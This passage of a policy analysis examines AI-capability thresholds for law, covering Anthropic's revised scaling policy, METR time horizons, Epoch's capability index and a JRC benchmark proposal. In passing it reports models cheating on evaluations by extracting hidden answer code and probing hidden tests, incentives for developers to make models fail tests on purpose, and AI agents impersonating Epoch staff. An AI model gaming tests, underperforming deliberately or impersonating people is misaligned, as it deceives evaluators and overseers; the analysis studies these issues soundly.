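A company can also avoid breaching a commitment by changing it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that unconditional commitment on 24 February 2026.

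Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors.

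Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models past the AI-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It can also pause at any other time, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

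In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He considers flexibility the new policy's basic design principle, so its exact wording matters less to him than it normally would. His objection about the broken promises holds even if Anthropic is right about competition. Competitors were an obvious problem in 2023, so an employee or customer who trusted the pledge could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had taken competition into account.

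Anthropic's argument is stronger against pausing alone for years than against any unconditional pause. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it remained a leading developer. OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition, with tighter conditions. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

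The old pledge was less exact than it sounded, because Anthropic decided which safeguards were adequate. An outsider could still have recognised a clear breach, such as Anthropic releasing a model without the required protections after saying the model had passed a threshold. Under the new conditions, an outsider would also need to know what competitors were about to develop, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know this itself.

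The policy had been losing checkable details for some time. The first version set a three-month interval between evaluations, and in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety buffer, a sixfold margin for further scaling. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. The second version extended the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement, because Anthropic did not think the science could support a precise buffer. That may well be true, but without a figure, nobody can measure how far the company falls short of the requirement.

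Between April and July 2026, Anthropic published four more revisions, two of which changed the AI-research threshold. Its board must approve each change in consultation with the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. California's 30-day notice rule does not require a large developer to get the state's permission for such changes.

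## METR's time horizon: capability in hours of human work

The thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have no unit. METR proposed one in March 2025, called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A legislature could state a threshold in this unit as briefly as one in FLOP, for example by requiring an outside evaluation of any model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours or more.

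An eight-hour time horizon would describe how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the first version from 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the hardest, which takes eight hours, is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

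METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks while being timed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeeded in two hours and eight hours, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, compared with an ordinary average of five. For tasks with no successful human time, a researcher usually estimated the length.

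Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p = 1/2), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with logarithms, as p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). A computer searches for the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

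The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives p = 0.8. Setting 0.8 = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β) means that (t / h)^β = 1/4, so:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

On the original tasks, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two figures imply that β = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58, which fixes the rest of the curve:

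| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The curve is so flat that doubling or halving the task length changes the odds of success only modestly. It also implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks of each approximate length, with almost no faulty ones.

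The 50% chance is also an average over tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Who an eight-hour law would cover

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 based on a larger set of 228 tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each using a different way to score attempts in which the model cheated. The invented law could apply its eight-hour threshold to the point estimate or to either end of the 95% confidence interval.

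| Model | Best estimate | 95% interval | Covered by best estimate? | Covered by lower end? | Covered by upper end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | no | no | yes, just |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | no | no | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | yes | no | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | yes | yes | yes |
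| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | none given | yes | unknown | yes |

GPT-5's upper limit of 480 minutes is exactly eight hours, so rounding could decide whether the law covers it. On the original tasks, its best estimate was 138 minutes and its upper limit 281, which would have left it outside the law under every rule. After METR changed the tasks and the software that ran them, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. A law that used this unit would have to name the version of the task suite.

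The lower-end rule favours a developer whose model is hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol would escape an outside evaluation under METR's standard scoring, even though its best estimate is well above eight hours. The upper-end rule has the opposite fault. It would have covered Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks because the model's interval stretched to 21 hours. The upper-end rule still seems the better choice because the only consequence is an evaluation. The case for it would be much weaker if the consequence were a duty to halt development.

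The law would also need someone to measure the horizon, which is already demanding. METR's tests usually take at least one to two weeks, and it does not test every important model. In early September 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A statutory tester would need the right to publish without the developer's consent.

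### Scoring attempts that cheat

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another case, it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

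Counting these attempts as successes would credit the model with work it did not do. METR's standard rule counts them as failures, but the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the loophole. The standard rule can therefore benefit a developer whose model cheats more, because the model can have a shorter horizon and fall outside the law. Discarding the attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in the table is 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work, even though no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

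METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI supplied for other benchmarks. That judgement may be sound, but a second evaluator could not derive it from the time horizon.

The scoring rule alone could decide whether a law based on time horizons applied to GPT-5.4. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives METR's estimates as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when cheating counts as success. A law could instead require the tester to close each loophole, run the task again and report the cheating rate separately. This would take longer, and the cheating rate would still depend partly on how the prompts were worded.

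### Whose eight hours?

The January suite has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the rest rely on estimates. In March, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could take anywhere from two to 32 hours.

These errors partly cancel out across many tasks unless they all go in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would change from 5.3 hours to about 2.3 or 12.3 hours. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excludes these attempts because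 people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

The choice of people matters even more than the averaging. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the staff who maintained METR's own code, on a small set of real software problems. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so a task that takes a contractor eight hours could take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. The models did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore describes its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project would need. A statute that said only "a skilled professional" could refer to either a contractor or a maintainer.

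### How the method moves the result

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and overstated the strongest models' 50% horizons. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction, and the law would no longer cover GPT-5 if its upper limit fell by any amount.

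METR then tried other defensible methods on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time:

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight hours or more? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method before the correction | about 14.5 hours | yes |
| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes | yes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | yes |
| Adjustment for random errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | no |
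| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | no |

Surprisingly, giving the model credit for easy tasks it had failed shortened its 50% horizon to 9 hours. Those failures had flattened the fitted curve, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. Removing them also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. A developer near the threshold could therefore improve its model's reliability on trivial tasks and no longer be covered by the law.

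About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered the estimate by 40%. A handful of machine-learning tasks accounted for most of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how strongly a few tasks can affect the estimate. *how to game the metr plot* raised a similar problem with the 2025 data, which had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. Under a law with an eight-hour threshold, a developer would have a reason to want a low score, and it is easier for a model to fail a few long tasks than to solve them.

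The horizon is therefore more reliable for tracking progress than for classifying a particular model. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%, and Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. In METR's January data, horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. At those rates, a twofold error in a model's horizon would bring it under the law about three or four months too early or too late. Like the EU's compute threshold, a fixed eight-hour threshold would soon cover models far behind the frontier.

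### Software tasks and other work

Since May 2026 METR has marked measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable, because it contains too few long tasks. The suite also covers a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with an eight-hour software horizon might therefore have a horizon of only 5 to 12 minutes when operating a computer by sight. The suite doesn't measure help with biological weapons, so a legislature worried about those would need a different test.

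Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can check the answer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and unrealistic, and objects that the sample of people timed on them was small and biased. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

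In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research tasks give far shorter horizons than METR's. By his account, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is evidence against using METR's horizon to predict how much of a job a model can do. The company data are less useful for setting a legal threshold, because employees choose which tasks to give a model and may give it harder ones as it improves.

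METR published an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) test public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and they add in the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

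Longer tasks should make it easier to tell a model with a 20-hour time horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon. Open-ended tasks are more like real research, but people have to judge the results, and competent judges may disagree.

### Hours and difficulty

Hours are a ratio scale for the length of a task, but a model with an eight-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a four-hour horizon.

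Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, so a task at level 10 takes one hour, one at level 11 takes two hours and one at level 13 takes eight. A model whose horizon grows eightfold, from one hour to eight, has then moved up three equal steps in difficulty. If human time does increase exponentially with difficulty, exponential growth in horizons could reflect steady progress in ability.

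METR's formula fits this interpretation because it depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon. With the slope for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any task by 2^0.58, or about 1.5. The chance of completing an eight-hour task would rise from 43% to 53%, which few people would call a doubling of capability. Treating hours as capability would also imply, strangely, that the single upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 was more progress than the whole previous history of AI, because it more than doubled the horizon.

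Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and that outside that range it rises roughly as METR assumes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

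A defender of the unit can reply that employers pay for working time. If a contractor charges by the hour, an eight-hour task costs twice as much as a four-hour one, however much harder it is. An attacker who would otherwise hire programmers faces the same costs. Hours may therefore be a better measure than any abstract score of ability for a law concerned with how much human work a model can replace.

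The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A 50% horizon gives the length of task a model has an even chance of completing, and an employer also has to pay someone to check the result and repair the failures. METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. It also cites a puzzling result from OpenAI's tests on freelance software jobs, in which the price of a job did not correlate with the model's success rate. If price is a fair guide to working time, success should have fallen as the price rose.

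The eight-hour law can work despite this dispute, because it only requires putting models in order. A law that barred horizons from more than doubling each year would also have a definite meaning, as a limit on the length of certain software tasks. But calling it a limit on the growth of capability would require evidence about difficulty that METR's hours do not provide.

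## Capability indices: one score from many benchmarks

The AI Act's presumption based on 10^25 operations is a proxy for whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. To compare capabilities directly, a regulator would need a common scale for all models, including those with no test in common. METR's measure in hours covers little besides software, so researchers have tried to build a broader scale from the results of many benchmarks.

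### Epoch's index: ability minus difficulty

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. The curve has the same S shape as METR's. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

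For example, ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 has an ability of 150, which is 4.6 points above the difficulty. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.97, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, is 15.4 points below the difficulty and should score about 4%. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so GPT-5 should score 59% on it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23%.

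Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance. A score reveals only the gap between them, so a high score could mean a strong model or an easy test. Models that take more than one benchmark provide the missing link, as in this invented example, where every slope is 1:

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Old model scores 73% on benchmark X | it is 1 unit above X |
| Middle model scores 88% on X | it is 2 units above X |
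| Middle model scores 27% on benchmark Y | it is 1 unit below Y |
| New model scores 73% on Y | it is 1 unit above Y |

Y must be 3 units harder than X, so the new model is 3 units above the old one, even though the two were never run on the same test. Real results are less consistent, so software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, one number per model accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average. Some of the prediction errors were systematic. Anthropic's models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and lower on a benchmark that uses images.

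Two models with the same index can therefore differ in the ability that a law is meant to control. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch built a separate cybersecurity index with 34 more tests. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a cybersecurity index but no general one, so a law based on the general index could not have classified it.

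A high index also doesn't guarantee useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tested six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, and none of them, including the two with the highest index, met its standard for an employee.

### Crossing the line without changing

Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. So would doubling the distances between those values and halving the slopes, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. Epoch's public index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Sonnet's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, so neither percentage measures how much more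 capable GPT-5 is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that the absolute values are meaningless by themselves and that Epoch may change the anchors.

An older model's score can change even if the anchors stay fixed. A new result for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which changes the estimated ability of every other model tested on it. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160 in June 2026, according to ProPakistani, and Epoch tables have listed it at 161.3 and 161.7. If a law required an outside evaluation of every model at 161.5 or above, GPT-5.5 Pro would be exempt at 161.3 and covered at 161.7, with no change to the model.

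These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. Epoch AI has estimated Claude Opus 4.5's score at 149.93, with a 90% interval from 146.57 to 152.57. If the legal threshold were GPT-5's score of 150, Claude Opus 4.5 would be exempt by 0.07 points, a difference far too small to detect. The only reason GPT-5 has no interval is that Epoch anchors the scale to it. If Epoch anchored the scale to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 would have an interval instead.

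On 4 November 2026 Epoch replaced its earlier method with a Bayesian one, which produces a probability distribution for each model's ability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison of models among the benefits. Such comparisons would suit a legal duty well. The duty could apply if the new model has at least a 50% chance of being more capable than a named reference model, or at least a 10% chance if the regulator wants to be cautious. Changing the anchors would not affect whether the duty applies.

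New data could still change old models' scores, so a legal index would also need frozen editions. Epoch does something similar for its mathematics and software indices, keeping the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimating only the models' abilities. With a frozen edition, a regulator could score a new model without changing the score of any old one. The regulator would have to publish a new edition when the benchmarks became too easy, and decide whether a model's status under the old edition carried over.

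### The Joint Research Centre's main component

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed a method specifically for the AI Act's definition. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published their study, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and reduce each row to one number by principal component analysis:

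1. Subtract the average from each column and divide by its spread, so that all benchmarks are on a comparable scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, which the study interprets as general capability.
3. Use the weights to calculate a score for each model.
4. Choose a reference model and use its score as the cut-off.

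The proposed tests are MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, which covers machine-learning engineering. Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrated the method with only the first four tests and 33 models. To score a model, they write its results as fractions, multiply each by a weight, add up the products and subtract 5.25:

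| Test | Weight | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 |

With the unrounded weights, GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scores 0.99, which becomes the cut-off. Nine of the 33 models reached it.

This test gives different results from the compute presumption. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about four times the EU's compute threshold to train, but scored 0.52 and would not count as having high-impact capabilities. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the threshold and scored 1.83, well above the cut-off. However, GPT-4o was only an illustrative reference, and according to the study, OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 was a more realistic one by July 2025. Choosing the reference would be a policy decision for the enforcement authority.

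### How stable the cut-off is

The first component explained 69% of the variation in the standardised scores, and the second another 18%. To test the method, Hobbhahn and colleagues disturbed the data and checked how much the ranking changed. They report the results as Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Converted into pairs of models that changed places, out of 528 possible pairs, the results are:

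| Disturbance | Kendall's tau | Pairs that changed places |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points on each score | 0.966 | 9 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 | 31 to 53 |

The study calls the method sufficiently robust for practical purposes. That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but a legal threshold depends on the scores of the few models near it. Mistral Large scored 0.942, just below the rounded cut-off of 0.99. With random noise of 2.5 points on each test, a model in its position would reach the cut-off about 35% of the time. Three more correct answers among GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would raise Mistral Large's score to about 0.992, above the rounded cut-off but below GPT-4o's more exact score of 0.993, so a regulation would have to specify the number of decimal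 places.

The demonstration data also contain obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed with 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. The robustness tests cannot reveal errors like these, because they compare the ranking only with altered versions of itself. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept and say a real one would need much more rigour.

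To save money, the study suggests testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next stage would exclude a model that scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively" on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% and 45.2%, which is below only the first threshold, so it would be excluded if failing one test is enough but would go on to the final stage if a model must fail both. The percentages are illustrative, but a legal text would have to specify which rule applies.

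### Annotated demand levels

Both of these methods infer a model's ability from the results of other models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) starts with the tasks instead. It uses 18 rubrics, each describing how much of one ability or kind of knowledge a task demands, from level 0 upwards. A language model applies the rubrics to each question. For example, a question might need level 4 in scientific knowledge and level 2 in logical reasoning.

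A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The result is a profile of 18 numbers instead of one score.

The paper tested this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Software given a question's demand levels was better at predicting whether a model would answer correctly than software given the question's text. The advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks. This matters for regulation because dangerous uses of a model will rarely look exactly like the test questions.

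A legislature could use such a profile to set separate thresholds, for example level 4 in both scientific knowledge and reasoning, without covering a model that is merely good at writing. Adding new models would not change old models' profiles, because the rubrics don't depend on which models are tested. But a different language model might rate the same questions differently, which could change an old model's profile. A regulator would have to fix the version of the rating model and have people check a sample of its ratings.

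Because the levels are ordinal, an ability of "3.4" has no exact meaning. Predicting whether a model will answer questions correctly is also not the same as predicting how much it would help an attacker.

### Why the steps may not be equal

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Critics argued in 2026 that benchmark results can establish which model is more capable, but not that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in capability. On this view, the equal steps come from the assumed curve.

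The objection is easiest to see by changing the scale. Suppose a new index starts at 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and doubles with every 5 points on Epoch's:

| | Epoch's index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1 |
| A model halfway between | 140 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 16 |

If E is a model's ability and F is a benchmark's difficulty on the new index, Epoch's formula becomes 1 / (1 + (F/E)^b), where b is a multiple of the old slope. This is METR's formula with different letters. The two indices predict exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so benchmark results can't show which index is better. But the second step is the same size as the first on Epoch's index and four times as large on the new one.

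The choice of 5 points has a basis in METR's time horizon. Epoch says that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of that horizon. Steady progress on Epoch's index and exponential growth in METR's time horizon can therefore describe the same improvement.

Epoch also assumes the shape of the curve. On its curve, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark takes about 71% as much extra ability as going from 50% to 73%. On a curve based on the normal distribution, which has a very similar shape, the figure is about 44%. Epoch further assumes that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and slope.

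Epoch AI calculates that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time. The formula gives each benchmark its own slope to allow for differences between them, but this works only if the shared curve is right. If it is wrong, some of the apparent acceleration could come from the new tests.

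Ho and colleagues have some independent evidence for their scale. Their index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA-diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This suggests that both measures track something real. It doesn't establish how much capability each step on the scale represents, because the fit would be much worse with hours instead of their logarithm, and the benchmark results can't show which of those is the right measure of capability.

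### Which duties need more than a ranking

The AI Act's phrase "match or exceed" needs only an order and a reference model. Other plausible duties need more:

| The duty applies if a model … | What the scale must provide |
|---|---|
| is at least as capable as reference model R | order |
| is among the ten most capable | order |
| is within 5 points of the most capable | equal steps, if 5 points should always mean the same |
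| has gained 5 points since its last evaluation | equal steps, for the same reason |
| belongs to a series that is improving twice as fast as before | equal steps |
| is 20% more capable than R | equal steps and a true zero |

A regulator could still adopt a 5-point rule as a convention, using a frozen edition of the index. This would make clear when the duty applied, but it would not justify claiming that 5 points matter as much at 150 as at 110.

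A rule about the pace of progress has a bigger problem, because the choice of scale can change whether progress counts as doubled. Anthropic's AI-research threshold, for example, refers to a doubled rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". If the normal pace is 14 points a year on Epoch's index, double the pace is 28 points. On the doubling index, a normal year multiplies ability by about 7, a gain of 6 times the starting value. Twice that gain multiplies ability by 13, which is only about 18.5 points on Epoch's index. A year with a gain of 20 points on Epoch's index would therefore count as doubled progress on the doubling index but fall well short on Epoch's.

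A duty that depends only on how models rank can still be hard to apply to the most capable ones. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. That gap is less than five months of progress, so the models' exact order was uncertain. If the duty instead used a reference model somewhat below the frontier, a regulator could judge more clearly whether the newest models exceeded it. The doubtful cases would be models close to the reference, which matter less.

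### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. On ARC-AGI's curve, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 index points, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 3.3. A single faulty question therefore distorts the estimate much more near the maximum score.

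A perfect score would imply infinite ability, so Epoch records it as 99.9%. If ARC-AGI were a model's only result, a score of 99.9% would place the model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% would place it 44 points above. Results from other benchmarks reduce this difference, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index still depends on which limit Epoch chooses.

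Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. It could therefore leave out a new model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark until someone built harder ones, so a legal index would need a rule that counts such a model as above the threshold.

The maximum score under the Joint Research Centre's formula is 4.90, for a model with 100% on all four tests. In early 2025, o3-mini already scored 3.11. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, cut-off and test instructions every six months, and removing a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its maximum. But if 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 95%, so the removal rule would never apply. The study would let the regulator lower the official maximum in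 such cases, but someone would have to find the errors first.

### Who would maintain an official index

Epoch already collects the data and publishes its code. Its index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *Overview* also discloses that Google DeepMind funded the original paper and that some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. Epoch has full rights over the index. This arrangement is reasonable for research, but a company that might be regulated under an official index should not fund its development, and a private organisation should not be able to change a legal threshold by updating its software.

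Scores reported under the same index name also may not be comparable. *Epoch AI*, an outside reference page about the organisation, reports that Anthropic has adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index for internal use with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and that the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If a law named only "the Epoch Capabilities Index", a developer might report scores from its own version.

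Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that a multidisciplinary expert group advise on benchmarks while the enforcement authority sets the reference model. They suggest using established benchmarks, with more than 100 citations as one possible indicator, and avoiding tests that cost more than $1,000 or take a skilled person over three days. These criteria would keep the work affordable, but they favour old question-and-answer tests over expensive agent tests, which are often more relevant to serious harm.

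Their proposal also requires the test questions to be public if developers assess their own models. Developers could then train on the questions, or train a model to fail them. Epoch worries mainly about companies that publish only their best results, but a legal threshold would give companies a reason to want low scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues think a poor score would damage a company's reputation, and that a regulator's higher result should prevail if the regulator used the same method. The risk to its reputation would do little to deter a company that could publish one score for customers and send another to the regulator.

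A public body that ran the tests itself, with some hidden questions, would avoid most of this. It would also have to keep those questions secret. Epoch reports that in October 2026, AI agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, but did not gain access to private data.

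## Illinois's annual audit: who checks, and against what

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a private auditor every year to check whether they have followed the state's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state had required such an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing comparable in California's or New York's law.

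### The terms of the audit

The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly set these terms:

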